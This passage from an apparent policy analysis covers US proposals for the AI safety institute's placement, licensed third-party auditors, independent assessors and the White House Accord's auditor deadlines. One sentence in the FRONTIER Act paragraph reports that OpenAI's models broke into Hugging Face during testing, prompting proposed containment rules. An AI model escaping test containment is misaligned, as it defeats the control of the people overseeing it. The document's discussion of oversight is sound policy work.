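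The bill also calls for a study of moving the institute out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote business, which can conflict with reporting that a company's product is dangerous. Some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War and State instead. Energy has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A security department might give the institute money and better access to classified work, but it would probably publish less, and developers might be less comfortable with it than with a measurement laboratory.

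The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), is more ambitious. It would authorize $100 million for the institute and move it out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce, according to Transformer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the institute would license private organizations to audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The institute would therefore influence who does the testing. The draft stalled over a provision to override state AI laws, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

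Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a committee vote in August and does not appear to have become law either. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules to it on containing models during tests, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

### Independent assessors and public criteria

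The Federation of American Scientists proposes a narrower remedy for the NSA's double role. It wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

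An assessor like this could notice that ten attempts are too few. It would be less useful against political pressure, because the centers depend on government contracts and the Defense Department includes the NSA. The centers would be independent of the companies, but that is easier to achieve than independence from the government.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Trump's order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that might get access to covered models, but a hospital can't find out whether it qualifies or how to qualify. Public criteria would fix this without revealing any test questions. This seems the easiest proposal to carry out, because NIST already writes such documents and the White House could request one at any time.

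The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire a more agreeable one next year. An auditor assigned by the clearinghouse wouldn't lose its next contract for giving a harsh verdict.

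The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should build up outside auditors under government supervision rather than simply create a stronger agency. The weak point is that the fee system would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, unless customers, insurers or the law made that costly.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

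Who picks the auditor has become an urgent question. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. AP noted in November that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the institute, isn't among those six companies.

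If each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement will have the weakness the clearinghouse is meant to remove. The companies also have less than a month left to find auditors, and the field has no official accreditation.

Auditors could take over some of the institute's work. An auditor can check that a company ran the safety tests it promised, kept the records and followed its own rules, but may never assess whether the tests were any good. The institute can run its own tests, compare different companies' models, and bring in government specialists who can recognize a dangerous answer.

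The accord could make the institute more important if the administration asks it to write the minimum standards or check the auditors' work, but no public document appears to give it either job. NIST is about to do similar work for companies that screen DNA orders, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft would have the institute license AI auditors. If the institute gets neither job under the accord, a developer could satisfy the White House with a private audit and would have less reason to spend time on the institute's tests.
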